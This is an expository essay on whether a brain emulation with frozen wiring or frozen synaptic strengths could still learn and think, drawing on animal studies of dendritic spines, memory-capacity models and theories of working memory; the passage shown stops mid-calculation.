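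Most new spines disappear, but training preserves many of them. Of the spines that trained mice grew in the first four days, 51% were still there on day 16 and 42% on day 120. In untrained mice the figures were 19% and 14%. The trained mice also lost more of their older spines, so by day 16 the total was back to normal, though the connections were different.

Xu and colleagues also left some trained mice without practice for four months. The mice were still good at reaching afterwards, and practising again caused no extra spine growth. Learning a new task, handling thin strands of pasta, did cause it. An emulation with frozen wiring should therefore be able to use the skills the brain had when it was scanned, even ones not practised for a long time, but it may have trouble learning new ones.

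Yang, Pan and Gan (2009), in *Stably maintained dendritic spines are associated with lifelong memories*, tested mice on the rotarod and counted the spines that each mouse had grown in the first two days and still had on day 7. Mice with more of these spines could keep running on a faster rod that day (correlation 0.93). The total number of new spines on day 7 had almost no relation to performance. The loss of old spines was also closely related to performance (correlation 0.94), so pruning may matter as much as growth. An emulation with frozen wiring could imitate pruning by reducing a connection's strength to zero, but it has no equally direct way to imitate the growth of a new one.

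These correlations do not prove that the spines caused the skill. A mouse that learns well for some other reason might also keep more of its new spines. In the reaching experiment, spines grew in the same hour that the mice began to succeed, so success may have led to the growth.

The two studies differ widely on how many new spines last. Yang and colleagues found that about 5% of new motor-cortex spines (2 of 42) remained three months after two days of training, while Xu and colleagues found that 42% remained after four months. Much of the difference may come from practice, since Xu's mice trained for 16 days and Yang and colleagues found that longer training saved more spines. Even the lower survival rate could matter, because Yang and colleagues estimate that a mouse keeps for life about 2 million of the spines it grows in two days of new experience, or about 0.04% of all its spines.

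### When does a new spine start to work?

A new spine can carry signals only once an axon has connected to it. Xu and colleagues thought that the spines they saw were probably active within the hour, because in brain slices new spines respond to glutamate, the main excitatory transmitter, just as older spines of the same size do. But that response shows only that the spine has working receptors, not that an axon is releasing glutamate onto it.

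Yang and colleagues were more cautious and assumed that only spines at least two days old had working synapses. In *Spine growth precedes synapse formation in the adult neocortex in vivo* (2006), Knott, Holtmaat and colleagues used electron microscopy and found that newly formed spines in adult mice often lacked synapses, while those that had lasted four days or more always had them. The earliest improvement in a skill therefore probably comes from existing synapses, with new spines starting to contribute over the next few days.

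Other measurements fit this slower timetable. The review *Cortical circuit dynamics underlying motor skill learning* reports that rats learning to reach for food had significantly more synapses per motor-cortex neuron by day 7. *Structural dynamics and stability of corticocortical and thalamocortical axon terminals* describes changes on the axon side of the synapse in mice learning the rotarod for a week. Axons from a neighbouring motor area formed new endings faster than usual. Axons from the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, kept more of their existing endings, particularly from day 4 onwards.

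The brain may also learn partly by choosing among spines that it has already grown. Young zebra finches learn their song by imitating an adult tutor. According to *Rapid spine stabilization and synaptic enhancement at the onset*, finches whose spines were turning over quickly before they first heard a tutor later copied the song better. In these birds, spines became more stable and grew larger within 24 hours of the first lesson. A frozen emulation could still enlarge the young spines that existed at the time of the scan, but it could not grow new ones.

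However, growing spines is not enough for learning. Mice with the mutation that causes fragile X syndrome, an inherited intellectual disability, grow new spines at a normal rate when they practise reaching but learn the task poorly. Receptors gradually build up in already stable spines in ordinary mice, but not in the mutants. So at least part of the skill seems to depend on strengthening old connections, which frozen wiring permits.

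### Erasing a skill with light

Akiko Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues came closest to a direct test in *Labelling and optical erasure of synaptic memory traces in the motor cortex* (2015). They marked the spines that changed as a mouse learned a skill, shrank them, and checked whether the mouse still had the skill.

The method uses an engineered protein called AS-PaRac1. Its messenger RNA carries a tag from the gene Arc, which sends it to parts of a dendrite where synapses have recently been active. Most of the protein comes from PSD-95, a scaffold molecule that collects in spines as they grow. The protein therefore builds up in spines that have just enlarged or formed. It also contains Rac1, which makes the spine shrink when blue light activates it.

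The team trained mice on the rotarod. A later review by Hayashi-Takagi with Hoshiba and colleagues reports that the training remodelled about 15% of spines in about 16% of the neurons in the upper layers of the motor cortex. UNC School of Medicine's statement on the experiment, *Erasing memories of mice with a beam of light*, gives a figure of about 100 marked spines in each neuron involved. When the researchers shone blue light on the motor cortex, the mice lost much of what they had learned, and those that had improved most in training lost the most. Mice without AS-PaRac1 kept the skill after receiving the same light.

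The researchers then shrank spines that had changed during a different motor task in the same part of the cortex, and the rotarod skill survived. They needed this control because any damage to the motor cortex might make a mouse clumsy. The skill evidently depended on the particular spines shrunk earlier rather than on the general health of the region.

According to the review *The Role of Rac GTPase in Dendritic Spine Morphogenesis and Memory*, light disrupted the skill immediately after training and one day later, but not two days later. The researchers' explanation is that by the second day the marker was labelling spines that had grown spontaneously, so the light was no longer hitting the spines involved in learning the skill. If so, the second-day result is not evidence that the memory had moved elsewhere, and the experiment does not show how long the skill depended on the original spines.

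The experiment is strong evidence that a new skill depends on recent changes at particular synapses, but it does not show that the skill needs new connections. The marker labels both new spines and old spines that have grown by at least half in volume, and the light shrinks both. The light would therefore have erased the skill even if it depended entirely on enlarged old spines, and frozen wiring rules out only new ones.

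A follow-up to the erasure experiment slightly favours changes in the strength of existing connections over the growth of new ones. When the team retrained the mice on the rotarod, many of the same spines enlarged again, whereas training on a different task mostly enlarged others. The light had apparently shrunk the original connections without removing them, and the mice could use them again. But this does not rule out a role for new spines, because some of those that enlarged again could have formed during the first training.

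Losing a connection is also different from never having had it. If half the crucial spines in a trained mouse were new, shrinking them would spoil the skill. But a mouse that could not grow those spines might have learned the same movements by strengthening other synapses, perhaps more slowly. Erasing spines after training can show which ones a normal brain used, but not whether a brain with frozen wiring could have learned the skill without them.

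Rac1 is also complicated to use because activating it can enlarge spines as well as shrink them. *Transient Photoactivation of Rac1 Induces Persistent Structural LTP Independent of CaMKII* (Saneyoshi, Suematsu and Hayashi, 2025) reported that briefly activating Rac1 with light can lastingly enlarge hippocampal spines. This does not overturn the result from Hayashi-Takagi's team, who used repeated, low-frequency pulses and confirmed under the microscope that marked spines shrank while their unmarked neighbours did not. But the outcome may depend on how and where researchers use the light.

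*Optogenetic Control of Synaptic AMPA Receptor Endocytosis Reveals Roles of LTD* (2018) introduced a tool that acts on synaptic strength more directly. It is a protein that lets researchers use light to control the removal of receptors from active synapses, a common way for synapses to weaken. The experiments showed that motor learning relies partly on this weakening. No equivalent tool yet exists for testing frozen wiring, which would require preventing new spines from forming during training while old ones strengthen and weaken normally. If mice learned the rotarod under those conditions and still had the skill a month later, new connections would seem helpful but unnecessary. If they lost the skill within days, that would set a limit on how long a frozen emulation could usefully train.

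### Myelin

Some learning may also need changes to something other than wiring or synaptic strength. Cells called oligodendrocytes produce myelin, a fatty insulation around axons that makes signals travel faster. In *Motor skill learning requires active central myelination* (2014), McKenzie, Ohayon and colleagues deleted a gene that adult mice need to make new oligodendrocytes. The mice were worse at learning to run on a wheel with unevenly spaced rungs, but mice that had learned the skill before the deletion could still do it.

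In *Rapid production of new oligodendrocytes is required in the earliest stages of motor-skill learning* (2016), Xiao, Ohayon and colleagues found that the altered mice fell behind within two or three hours of starting on the wheel. This seems too fast for new cells to wrap many axons in myelin, so the young cells may be helping in some other way. The experiment still tests what happens without a structural change more directly than any of the spine experiments, because the researchers prevented the change before training began.

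An emulation with frozen wiring could still include myelin changes, most simply by letting the travel time of signals along each axon vary. If the builders also froze those travel times, the mouse results suggest that a copy might be slightly slow to learn new movements, starting in its first few hours.

### Eight hours, three days and three months

Suppose a surgeon's emulation starts work in a simulated hospital. It has to learn its colleagues' names, find its way around the building and master an unfamiliar stitch. Its wiring is frozen, but it accurately models lasting changes in the strength of existing connections. The run lengths in the table are in the emulated brain's own time, since a fast computer might simulate three months in an afternoon.

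| Length of run | What researchers have measured in animals | What the emulation would probably lose (inference) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight hours | Place fields form in one lap. Extra spines appear within an hour of motor training. Mice that cannot make new oligodendrocytes fall behind on a running skill within two or three hours. | Little that anyone would notice. It might learn the stitch slightly more slowly if myelin is frozen too. |
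| Three days | Shrinking recently formed and enlarged spines erases a new skill. Spines older than about two days probably carry working synapses. | Some progress on the stitch, especially improvement between practice sessions. It would probably keep the names and the layout. |
| Three months | Spines that last a week closely track skill. Between 5% and 42% of the spines grown in training survive for three or four months. Adult mice keep about 86% of their existing spines over five months. | Part of the lasting benefit of practice, and perhaps some ease in learning new things. It would probably keep its old skills and memories. |

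The eight-hour estimate is the safest, because the surgeon would use old knowledge for most of the day and existing synapses can store the memory of a new place almost at once. The rats that forgot an object's position within six hours are not clear evidence against this estimate, because they had lost the ability to make protein, which affects changes in synapse strength as well as the growth of new connections.

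After three days, the estimate depends much more on the surgeon's task. The best evidence about spines concerns movement, so the stitch is most likely to suffer. No comparable experiment has tested memory for names, because these experiments use mice, which don't learn names. The fear studies find more synapses on the cells that store a memory, so memory for facts and events may also come to use new connections, but how soon it would need them is unknown. Sandberg and Bostrom allowed an emulation to go without new neurons for a few days, but these results give some reason to be more careful about going without new spines for that long.

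At three months the surgeon's old abilities should still be largely intact. Mice that learned the rotarod at one month old could still do it at four months, after losing about 30% of the spines they had when they learned it. A frozen emulation would lose none. New learning would have to fit into the existing synapses, and the mouse result doesn't show whether those synapses would have enough room.

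Freezing the wiring would also make some temporary connections permanent. Yang and colleagues estimate that most of the spines a mouse grows on a given day last only about a day and a half. A scan would capture some of the surgeon's short-lived spines, and the emulation would then keep them for good. Its rules for changing connection strength could weaken the useless ones, but over three months this weakening would have to substitute for the spine removal that a living brain also relies on.

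## Could the existing connections go on learning if no new ones formed?

An emulation that ran indefinitely with frozen wiring would have to fit everything it learned into the synapses it had on the day of the scan. It could probably do this for a long time, because synapses can take many strengths and some may not yet store anything. But in simple models of memory, a network that can only adjust strengths eventually runs out of capacity. After that, it either loses the ability to recall memories or overwrites old ones. How much this would limit a person depends partly on where the brain keeps its memories, which neuroscientists have not settled.

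### Where the brain keeps its memories

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists in late 2024 for *What are memories made of?*, and 70.5% agreed that long-term memory consists mainly of lasting changes in connectivity and synaptic strengths, rather than in molecular details. Because that statement covers both wiring and strength, the result doesn't show how many of them think new memories could last without new wiring.

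Respondents agreed less on more specific questions. About 46% thought someone could in principle read a particular memory, such as a password, from a static snapshot of a brain that included its molecules, and 32% thought not. The median respondent gave a 41% chance that a well-preserved brain would hold enough information to decode at least some memories, but answers clustered around 10% and 75%. The median estimate of the chance of making an emulation that reproduced the original's long-term memory was 40%, or 62% if researchers could also record from that brain's cells beforehand. The median respondent expected the first human emulation around 2125. Fewer than one in eight of the scientists invited took part, and some who agreed with the majority view added that it was "wild speculation".

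Hoshiba and colleagues describe an experiment that provides some of the best evidence for wiring in particular. Mice given anisomycin had apparently forgotten a fear, but light brought it back. A day after training, the hippocampal cells involved had neither the extra spines nor the stronger synapses that such learning normally produces.

With or without anisomycin, cells in one part of the hippocampus that had been active during training were more likely to connect to cells in the next part that had also been active than to other cells there. The experimenters proposed that this pattern of connections stores the memory, while stronger synapses allow ordinary reminders to retrieve it.

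Even if each new memory needs its own pattern of connections, an emulation with frozen wiring might still be able to form memories. The drugged cells had no extra spines, so most of the pattern had probably existed before the training. Learning may have picked out cells that were already linked, which a frozen emulation could also do. The spine counts are not conclusive, because a cell could have grown some spines while losing as many others. Some strengthening may also have survived the drug, because when the drugged mice returned to the place where they had been shocked, their memory cells still became active more often than chance would predict.

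Other experiments support the idea that a memory can persist after an animal has lost access to it. Roy, Muralidhar and colleagues (2018) call such memories "silent" in *Silent memory engrams as the basis for retrograde amnesia*. The same thing seems to happen in ordinary forgetting. In *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development*, mice learned to fear a place at 17 days old, an age from which adult mice normally remember little. At 63 days, shining light on the cells that had been active during the training made the mice freeze in fear. An emulation's operators could activate chosen neurons directly, so they might be able to recover such memories when the emulated person could not.

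A minority of neuroscientists suspect that part of a memory is stored inside the cell. Abraham, Jones and Glanzman (2019), in *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?*, accept that the vast majority of studies support a role for synapses, but say that conclusive proof is still missing. One candidate for storage inside the cell is a lasting change in ion channels that makes the neuron fire more easily. Another is a change in epigenetic marks, which are chemical marks on DNA and its packaging that affect which genes a cell uses. *Structural, Synaptic, and Epigenetic Dynamics of Enduring Memories* considers these marks, alongside changes at synapses, as a possible reason some memories last for weeks or months.

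Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues note that spines on mature hippocampal neurons disappear when the cells are chilled and reappear in the same places on rewarming. People who undergo surgery at very low body temperatures keep their memories. These observations are difficult to explain if memories lie only in the positions of spines. Something must guide the spines back, and it could be the axon on the other side of the synapse or a molecule inside the dendrite.

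If some memory is stored inside cells, frozen wiring would be less of a handicap, because changes within cells could continue. But the emulation would have to include those changes, and a scan that recorded only the shapes of cells would probably miss them.

### How much wiring and strength can hold

Information theory gives a rough idea of how much learning the freeze would rule out. Suppose 100 axons pass close to a neuron, and it has synapses with 10 of them. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose the 10, so the choice carries about 44 bits of information, or 4.4 bits per synapse. (One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.) If each synapse could have only four strengths, the strengths would carry 2 bits per synapse, or 20 in total. In this example, most of the information is in the choice of partners.

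The same reasoning works for a whole region of cortex. A possible contact is a place where an axon passes within about 2 micrometres of a dendrite, close enough for a new spine to bridge the gap. If a fraction f of the possible contacts have a synapse, and any arrangement of synapses is allowed, the wiring carries

H(f) = −f log₂ f − (1 − f) log₂(1 − f)

bits per possible contact. Anatomical estimates put the number of possible contacts at three to nine times the number of actual synapses. For f = 0.2, which is within that range,

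H(0.2) = 0.2 × 2.32 + 0.8 × 0.32 ≈ 0.72

Only a fifth of the possible contacts have a synapse, so 0.72 bits per possible contact comes to 0.72 / 0.2, or about 3.6 bits per actual synapse. Across the whole anatomical range, the figure is 2.8 to 4.5 bits. These are upper limits because neighbouring axons often carry similar signals, and swapping one for another would then change little. Two neurons can also share several synapses, and adding another only strengthens their existing connection.

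The best-known estimate of how many strengths a synapse can have comes from Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*. In rat hippocampus, they looked for places where one axon had made two or more synapses on the same dendrite. Such synapses have had the same signals on both sides, so perfectly precise learning would make them identical, and any difference in size shows how imprecise it is. The differences were small enough for a synapse to have about 26 distinguishable strengths, or 4.7 bits. A more recent analysis from the same laboratory, reported by Neuroscience News, found 24 categories of strength and 4.1 to 4.6 bits.

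These figures suggest that wiring accounts for roughly two-fifths of what a synapse could record and strength for the rest. Freezing the wiring would preserve what it already stores, so a pianist's emulation could still play the pieces she knew, but it could not form new connections to store another.

### What a fixed network can actually recall

How much a brain could remember depends on what its neurons can retrieve by signaling to each other, not just on how many states its synapses can take. In models that include retrieval, the strength of connections appears to matter much less for memory, and the wiring much more.

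The simplest model of this kind of learning is the Willshaw model, in which a memory is a set of neurons that fire together and every synapse is either off or on. Learning a memory switches on all the existing synapses between neurons in the set. The network recalls the memory when part of the set becomes active and activates the rest through those synapses. Knoblauch and Sommer (2016), in *Structural Plasticity, Effectual Connectivity, and Memory in Cortex*, give the model's maximum capacity as 0.69 bits per synapse when all neurons connect to each other. Even if synapses can take any strength, a network that learns by the usual kind of strengthening stores less than one bit per synapse, according to *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia*. Letting the network move its synapses to where they are useful can raise this to several bits.

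The cortex is also far from fully connected. Even within the same small region, the chance that one neuron connects to another is only about 10%. If a new memory involved 50 such neurons, each would receive signals from only about five of the others, which may be too few to complete the memory from a partial reminder. A living brain can slowly add the missing connections, but a frozen emulation would have to use a larger set of neurons or would recall the memory less reliably.

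The 10% figure applies to memories unrelated to the existing wiring, and most adult learning is probably not like that. A surgeon learning a variation on a familiar operation can use connections formed over years of surgery. If she took up Mandarin, her brain would have fewer useful connections to start from. A permanent freeze should therefore do less harm to learning within a person's own field than to learning something quite new.

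These models use extremely simple neurons and random memories, so they are a poor basis for predicting how many facts an emulation could learn. They do imply that, for an emulation that runs permanently, spare capacity in the synaptic strengths is useful only if the synapses connect the right neurons.

### Synapses in reserve

Some of the missing connections may already exist but be inactive. A silent synapse has NMDA receptors, which help to trigger learning, but lacks the AMPA receptors that carry most ordinary signals, so it does almost nothing until learning adds them. In 2022, researchers examined 2,234 synapses on neurons in the visual cortex of adult mice and found that about a quarter lacked AMPA receptors. Neuroscientists had previously thought that silent synapses were common in young brains but rare in adults. These silent synapses were at the tips of filopodia, thin protrusions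 that are less developed than ordinary spines. The researchers could switch one on by repeatedly activating it together with its neuron.

A frozen emulation could use these silent synapses too, because they would already be part of the scanned wiring and adding receptors changes only their strength. But a silent synapse that switches on affects the rest of the network much as a new connection would.

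A crude calculation suggests that this reserve might last a little over three years. Yang and colleagues estimated that the spines a mouse gains from two days of new experience and keeps for life make up about 0.04% of all its spines. If silent synapses could replace such spines one for one, a reserve of 25% would last for about 1,250 days with that much new experience. It could last much longer, because most days bring less new experience and synapses that weaken could return to the reserve. It could also run out sooner, because a silent synapse is useful only if it happens to join the right pair of neurons.

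In a living brain the reserve also keeps changing. Filopodia form and disappear, so a neuron can make contact with one partner after another and keep the contacts with those whose signals fit with its own. The frozen emulation would have only the filopodia present at the moment of the scan. As it used up the well-placed ones, the rest would be less and less likely to help.

### Filling up and overwriting

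The Willshaw model shows how a fixed network fills up. Suppose each memory activates k neurons at random out of n. After M memories, the proportion of existing synapses that are on is

p = 1 − (1 − k²/n²)^M

With 1,000 neurons and 50 in each memory, half the synapses are on after about 277 memories, and 92% after 1,000. As more synapses turn on, a reminder activates more neurons that don't belong to the memory. Because all the memories use the same synapses, recall eventually fails for old and new ones alike, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

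*Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity* compares networks of this size with and without rewiring, each given 25 batches of memories. The fixed network suffered catastrophic forgetting as it approached its limit. The network that could rewire kept its early memories and gradually became worse at storing new ones, which is closer to what happens as people age. The fixed network had to learn 12 memories per batch and the other only 4, so the comparison shows that the two networks fail in different ways, but not how much extra memory rewiring provides.

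Real synapses can weaken as well as strengthen, so an emulation need not fill up like this. But as synapses weaken, new memories gradually replace old ones. Modellers call such networks palimpsests, after manuscripts that scribes scraped clean and wrote on again. Some models reduce this loss by giving each synapse several states, some of which change only very slowly. Old memories still fade unless the slowest state never changes, but synapses that never change cannot store new memories, so the network would fill up again.

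Some evidence suggests that a real brain can run out of room to strengthen its synapses. In a 1998 experiment, researchers removed the hippocampus on one side of rats' brains and repeatedly stimulated the main input to the remaining one until, in some rats, its synapses could hardly get any stronger. Those rats were bad at learning where a hidden platform was in a pool of water, while rats whose synapses could still strengthen learned it normally. This supports the idea that saturation prevents learning, but the electrodes caused saturation within days by driving a huge number of synapses at once. Ordinary experience changes far fewer synapses, and nobody has seen it saturate a healthy hippocampus.

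The brain may be big enough that a person with fixed wiring could keep learning for 90 years without filling it. But an emulation could run indefinitely, and on a fast computer it could live through centuries, so it would eventually have to forget in order to learn. Living people also forget a great deal, but frozen wiring might leave the emulation fewer ways to protect what it most needed to keep.

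Frozen wiring might cause problems in the hippocampus first. According to one influential theory, the hippocampus stores new experiences quickly and replays them to the cortex over weeks or months, until the cortex can retain them on its own. If the slow cortical part relies on new connections, a frozen emulation would transfer its memories less completely. Memories of events after the scan would depend on the hippocampus for longer, taking up room needed for later ones.

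A memory test could show how much this matters. People learn a list of words better in two ten-minute sessions on different days than in one twenty-minute session. Knoblauch and Sommer think rewiring helps explain this spacing effect. The first session uses all the suitable synapses that already exist, and the gap gives the brain time to grow more for the second. If they are right, a frozen emulation should benefit less from long gaps between sessions. Psychologists have other explanations, such as differences in people's surroundings and moods from one day to the next. If these explain the effect instead, the emulation should show a normal spacing effect.

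Frozen wiring would also limit how well the emulation adapted to a new body. After a monkey loses a limb, the part of its cortex that dealt with the limb starts responding to other parts of the body, in some cases across more than a centimetre of tissue. Researchers have found axons that grew several millimetres into the affected area. If nothing joined the two areas before, changing the strength of existing synapses could not substitute for a connection that long. An emulated person might need such a change only if their new body was very different from their old one.

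### Keeping the brain stable

Most of these losses would build up slowly. Instability could appear much sooner, through the runaway strengthening that simple learning rules can cause.

The living brain has several ways to stop runaway activity, and some of them involve rewiring. In some models, a neuron that fires too little grows extra synapses and one that fires too much loses some. Frozen wiring would remove this safeguard. Neurons can also turn all their incoming synapses up or down together, which is called synaptic scaling. The emulation could keep this process because it changes only the strengths of synapses. An accurate model of scaling would probably prevent most runaway activity, but it would have to compensate for the missing rewiring.

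One theory holds that synapses grow stronger overall during the day and that sleep weakens them again, sparing those that matter most. In the single-neuron model of *Sleep-Dependent Synaptic Down-Selection (II)*, training can raise a neuron's total synaptic strength by about 25% before sleep brings it back down. If every day added another 25% and nothing reduced it, the total would nearly double in three days. But each synapse has a maximum strength, so the neuron would lose the differences between its synapses as more of them reached that maximum.

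Frozen wiring does not prevent this weakening, so a frozen emulation could still benefit from sleep and would probably need it. However, it could not remove spines. In young mice learning a new movement, sleep prunes some of the new spines and strengthens others. An emulation that grows no spines has less need for such pruning.

The most dangerous mistake would therefore be to disable too many other processes along with the formation of new connections. If the builders kept the rules for strengthening connections but left out scaling or the weakening that happens in sleep, the emulation could become unstable within days, with activity spreading out of control or every neuron responding to everything. If they kept those processes and modelled them well, the more likely result is a person who finds unfamiliar subjects harder each year and slowly loses older memories to newer ones.

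The operators would probably notice the first kind of failure quickly, because they could monitor how often every neuron fired. Overwriting would be harder to detect, because the emulation might not know what it had forgotten. The operators would have to keep the original scan and ask both copies the same questions.

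## Could a mind think with its synaptic strengths frozen too?

An emulation with frozen synaptic strengths would have to think using only electrical activity and short-term plasticity. That is probably enough for a conversation about familiar things, because the leading theories of working memory rely on little else. Simple networks can learn a new task without changing any synaptic strengths. An hour of hard thought about something new is much more doubtful, and nobody has tested a whole brain with its strengths frozen.

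### The argument from speed

David Dalrymple, a programmer and AI researcher known online as davidad, has proposed a plan for emulating human brains within about 15 years. In *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?* (2023), an online dialogue with Anders Sandberg and others, he gives a standard argument for ignoring most of the brain's chemistry. People react to things quickly, so each neuron involved must respond even faster. In that time a chemical can diffuse only across the tiny gap of a synapse, so all other signalling must be electrical. In the brain, a voltage difference can exist only across a membrane. The argument concludes that thinking depends on membranes and synapses, and that a scan can leave out the rest.

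A commenter, Tsvi, objected that the argument is about reactions that take three seconds, while most of what people care about takes more than five minutes of thinking. Longer thinking may need changes in synaptic strength. Tsvi suggested that a model with frozen strengths might perform tasks already "compiled into low-level code" but be unable to think anything through.

A little arithmetic shows where the argument from speed works. Suppose a chemical process in a neuron drifts towards a new level with a time constant T. After a time t, it has covered this fraction of the distance:

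1 − e^(−t/T)

If T is eight hours, the process completes about 1% of its change in five minutes and 63% in eight hours. An emulation could freeze such a process for five minutes with hardly any error. But lasting changes in synaptic strength can be much faster. In the treadmill experiments on mice, synapses in the hippocampus strengthened by the next lap, about 15 seconds later. The argument from speed therefore doesn't rule out that a minute of thought depends on such changes.

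Dalrymple told Tsvi that an upload made by any process he knows of would probably be unable to learn or form memories, and he doesn't claim that a mind could think with its synaptic strengths frozen. They disagree about how much thinking such an upload could still do.

Another commenter suggested that a mind could still do quite a lot with its synaptic strengths frozen, because a new thought doesn't require a new memory. Most people have never thought about an upside-down purple tree, but they can imagine one and answer questions about it straight away by combining ideas they already have.

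Steven Byrnes, a researcher who is sceptical of emulating brains without first understanding them, points out that some neurons respond to events several hours old. An animal that eats an unfamiliar food and feels sick a few hours later learns to avoid the taste, but not if the sickness comes within minutes. The likely reason is two molecular changes in the insular cortex that start 15 to 30 minutes after the new taste. One wears off after about three hours and the other after about eight.

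An emulation with frozen strengths couldn't learn to avoid the food in any case, so we can learn little about thinking from this example. More relevantly, Byrnes suspects, without experimental evidence, that people find it easier to use an idea they had three hours ago than one they last thought about yesterday. If slow chemistry is responsible, an emulation without it might lose track of a morning's work by the afternoon.

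The most pessimistic estimate comes from djbinder, who wrote on the forum LessWrong in 2026 that a frozen emulation might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but no longer. No experiment supports this estimate either. Whether it is too low depends largely on how the brain holds a thought.

### Keeping a thought in mind by firing

Someone multiplying 17 by 6 in their head might work out 10 × 6, then remember the 60 while working out 7 × 6. This uses working memory, and neuroscientists have three main accounts of how it works.

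The oldest explanation is that neurons representing the number keep firing until the person no longer needs it. According to *Intermittent rate coding and cue-specific ensembles support working memory* (2024), researchers found such sustained firing in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys in the 1970s, and others have since found it in many brain areas and in humans.

A single neuron forgets its input within a few hundredths of a second, but a group of neurons that excite each other can remember for much longer. Let r be the group's firing rate, τ the time constant of one neuron, and w the strength with which the group excites itself. After the stimulus ends,

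τ dr/dt = −r + wr

so the activity fades with a time constant of τ/(1 − w). If τ is 10 milliseconds and w is 0.99, the activity lasts for about a second. If w is 0.999, it lasts for about ten. No synapse has to change at any point, so this kind of memory would survive frozen strengths.

By the same formula, a scanning error that made w 0.998 instead of 0.999 would make the memory last half as long. A living brain may be able to correct such errors by slowly adjusting its synapses, but a frozen emulation could not. More realistic models are less sensitive, because their neurons settle into a stable pattern of firing that small errors do not destroy.

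Good evidence links sustained firing to performance. *Asynchronous firing and off-states in working memory maintenance* (2025) explains that animals make more mistakes on trials with weaker firing, and that the firing also varies with task difficulty.

However, the firing is often patchy. In *A theory of working memory without consciousness or sustained activity* (2017), people had to remember where a square had appeared until after a delay. Brain activity related to the square disappeared and came back during the delay, even when they had seen it clearly. If someone can still report the position after the activity has disappeared, something else must have stored it in the meantime.

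### Keeping a thought in mind with temporary changes

In 2008 Gianluigi Mongillo, Omri Barak and Misha Tsodyks proposed that working memory is held in the synapses. When a neuron fires, its outgoing synapses release transmitter more readily for a second or so, an effect called facilitation. The neurons that represent an item can then fall silent, and a weak input to the whole network will make them fire again, because their connections with each other are temporarily stronger.

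The model gives each synapse an effect of A × u × x. Here A is its lasting strength, u is the share of the available transmitter that a spike releases, and x is how much transmitter is available. If the sending neuron fires at rate r, then

du/dt = (U − u)/τ_F + U(1 − u)r

dx/dt = (1 − x)/τ_D − uxr

Firing raises u above its resting value U and reduces x, and then both return to rest. Freezing the strengths fixes A but lets u and x keep changing, so this kind of memory would survive too.

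Facilitation alone fades too quickly to explain some results. With a τ_F of 1.5 seconds, only about 0.1% of the boost remains after ten seconds of silence. But researchers have used magnetic pulses to revive memories that had left no detectable activity, apparently after delays of about that length. Grover and Heintschel (2026) explain in *Synaptic footprints of time in working memory* that Mongillo and Tsodyks have therefore added a slower process called augmentation. Augmentation lasts for tens of seconds. With a time constant of 20 seconds, about 61% of the boost would remain after ten.

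Augmentation could also explain how people remember the order of things they have heard only once. It builds up each time an item's neurons fire, so earlier items end up with stronger synapses than later ones. Grover and Heintschel point out that blocking augmentation should make people forget the order but not the items. They call the model conceptual because it isn't based on particular recordings from neurons.

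Mongillo and Tsodyks roughly estimate that this system could hold about 100 items, if each item needs refreshing every ten seconds and a refresh takes a tenth of a second. People can usually repeat only about four in order, so they may be limited by how well they can retrieve items. If so, frozen strengths would leave an emulation's working memory as large as the original's, provided the builders had included augmentation.

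### The problem of new combinations

Facilitation is poorly suited to storing combinations of features. Suppose someone sees a red cup and a blue plate. The neurons for red, blue, cup and plate all fire, and facilitation strengthens their outgoing synapses. It would strengthen the same synapses if the cup were blue and the plate red, because facilitation depends only on the sending neuron. To remember which colour goes with which object, the brain has to store information about the pairs.

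Fiebig and Lansner (2017), in *A Spiking Working Memory Model Based on Hebbian Short-Term Potentiation*, proposed that synapses do this through fast Hebbian changes, which occur between neurons that fire together. The changes would connect red with cup and blue with plate, but not red with plate or blue with cup.

Experiments have found a suitable change. According to *Neural mechanisms of attending to items in working memory* (2019), stimulation too weak to cause a lasting change can still strengthen particular synapses for several minutes. Unlike facilitation, this strengthening partly involves the receiving neuron. Most of the evidence comes from outside the prefrontal cortex, though. *An Indexing Theory for Working Memory Based on Fast Hebbian Plasticity* (2020) extends the idea to connections from the prefrontal cortex to the areas that store long-term memories, which would let the prefrontal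 cortex point to facts a person already knows. Experiments provide some support for fast Hebbian change within the prefrontal cortex, but it is only a prediction for the connections to those other areas.

One objection is that these changes are too slow. *Robust Short-Term Memory without Synaptic Learning* (2013) states that lasting changes in synaptic strength need at least minutes to take effect, while some kinds of memory work within a second. The treadmill experiments suggest that synapses in the hippocampus can change faster than that. They don't show that prefrontal synapses can change as fast, or that people use such changes to remember a coloured cup.

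| Account of working memory | What stores the information | How long it lasts | With frozen strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sustained firing | Activity going round in loops | As long as the firing continues | Survives |
| Facilitation and augmentation | Temporary boosts that depend on the sending neuron | Seconds to tens of seconds, or longer if refreshed | Survives |
| Fast Hebbian change | Temporary boosts between neurons that fire together | Minutes | Depends on how the builders freeze the model |

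Fast Hebbian change complicates the definition of frozen strengths. It fades within minutes, so it counts as short-term plasticity and the emulation should keep it. But it seems to share some machinery with lasting change, so a builder who switched off the rule for lasting change might switch off both. The emulated person could then discuss old friends normally but struggle to remember which of two strangers was the doctor and which the lawyer. A builder could avoid this by letting the synapses change as usual but making every change fade after a few minutes.

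These accounts can all be partly right, and the brain may use different mechanisms for different tasks. Amnesic patients who cannot form lasting memories of events can usually still hold a conversation, so for short spells of thought, which account is right matters less than it might seem.

### Learning without changing a synapse

Conversation also involves learning. Someone who notices that a joke has fallen flat will try a different kind, and someone playing a new card game improves after a few hands. Networks can do some of this learning with activity alone, even though it seems to require lasting changes in synaptic strength.

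Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) demonstrated this in *Learning to reinforcement learn* with an artificial network and a simple gambling game. On each turn the network chooses left or right, and each side has its own chance of paying out. The program picks these chances at random before the game and keeps them the same for 100 turns. A good player tries both sides, works out which pays more often, and then mostly sticks with it.

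The network first played 20,000 games while a standard training method adjusted its weights. The researchers then fixed the weights and gave it 300 new games. Before each turn the network received its previous choice a, the resulting reward r and the turn number t, and its activity h changed according to

h(t) = F(h(t−1), a(t−1), r(t−1), t)

The weights determine F, which stays the same throughout the test. The network still improves during each game, because h depends on everything that has happened since the first turn.

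Suppose left has paid on three of four tries and right on one of three. A statistician with no initial preference could estimate the chance of a payout as

(wins + 1) / (tries + 2)

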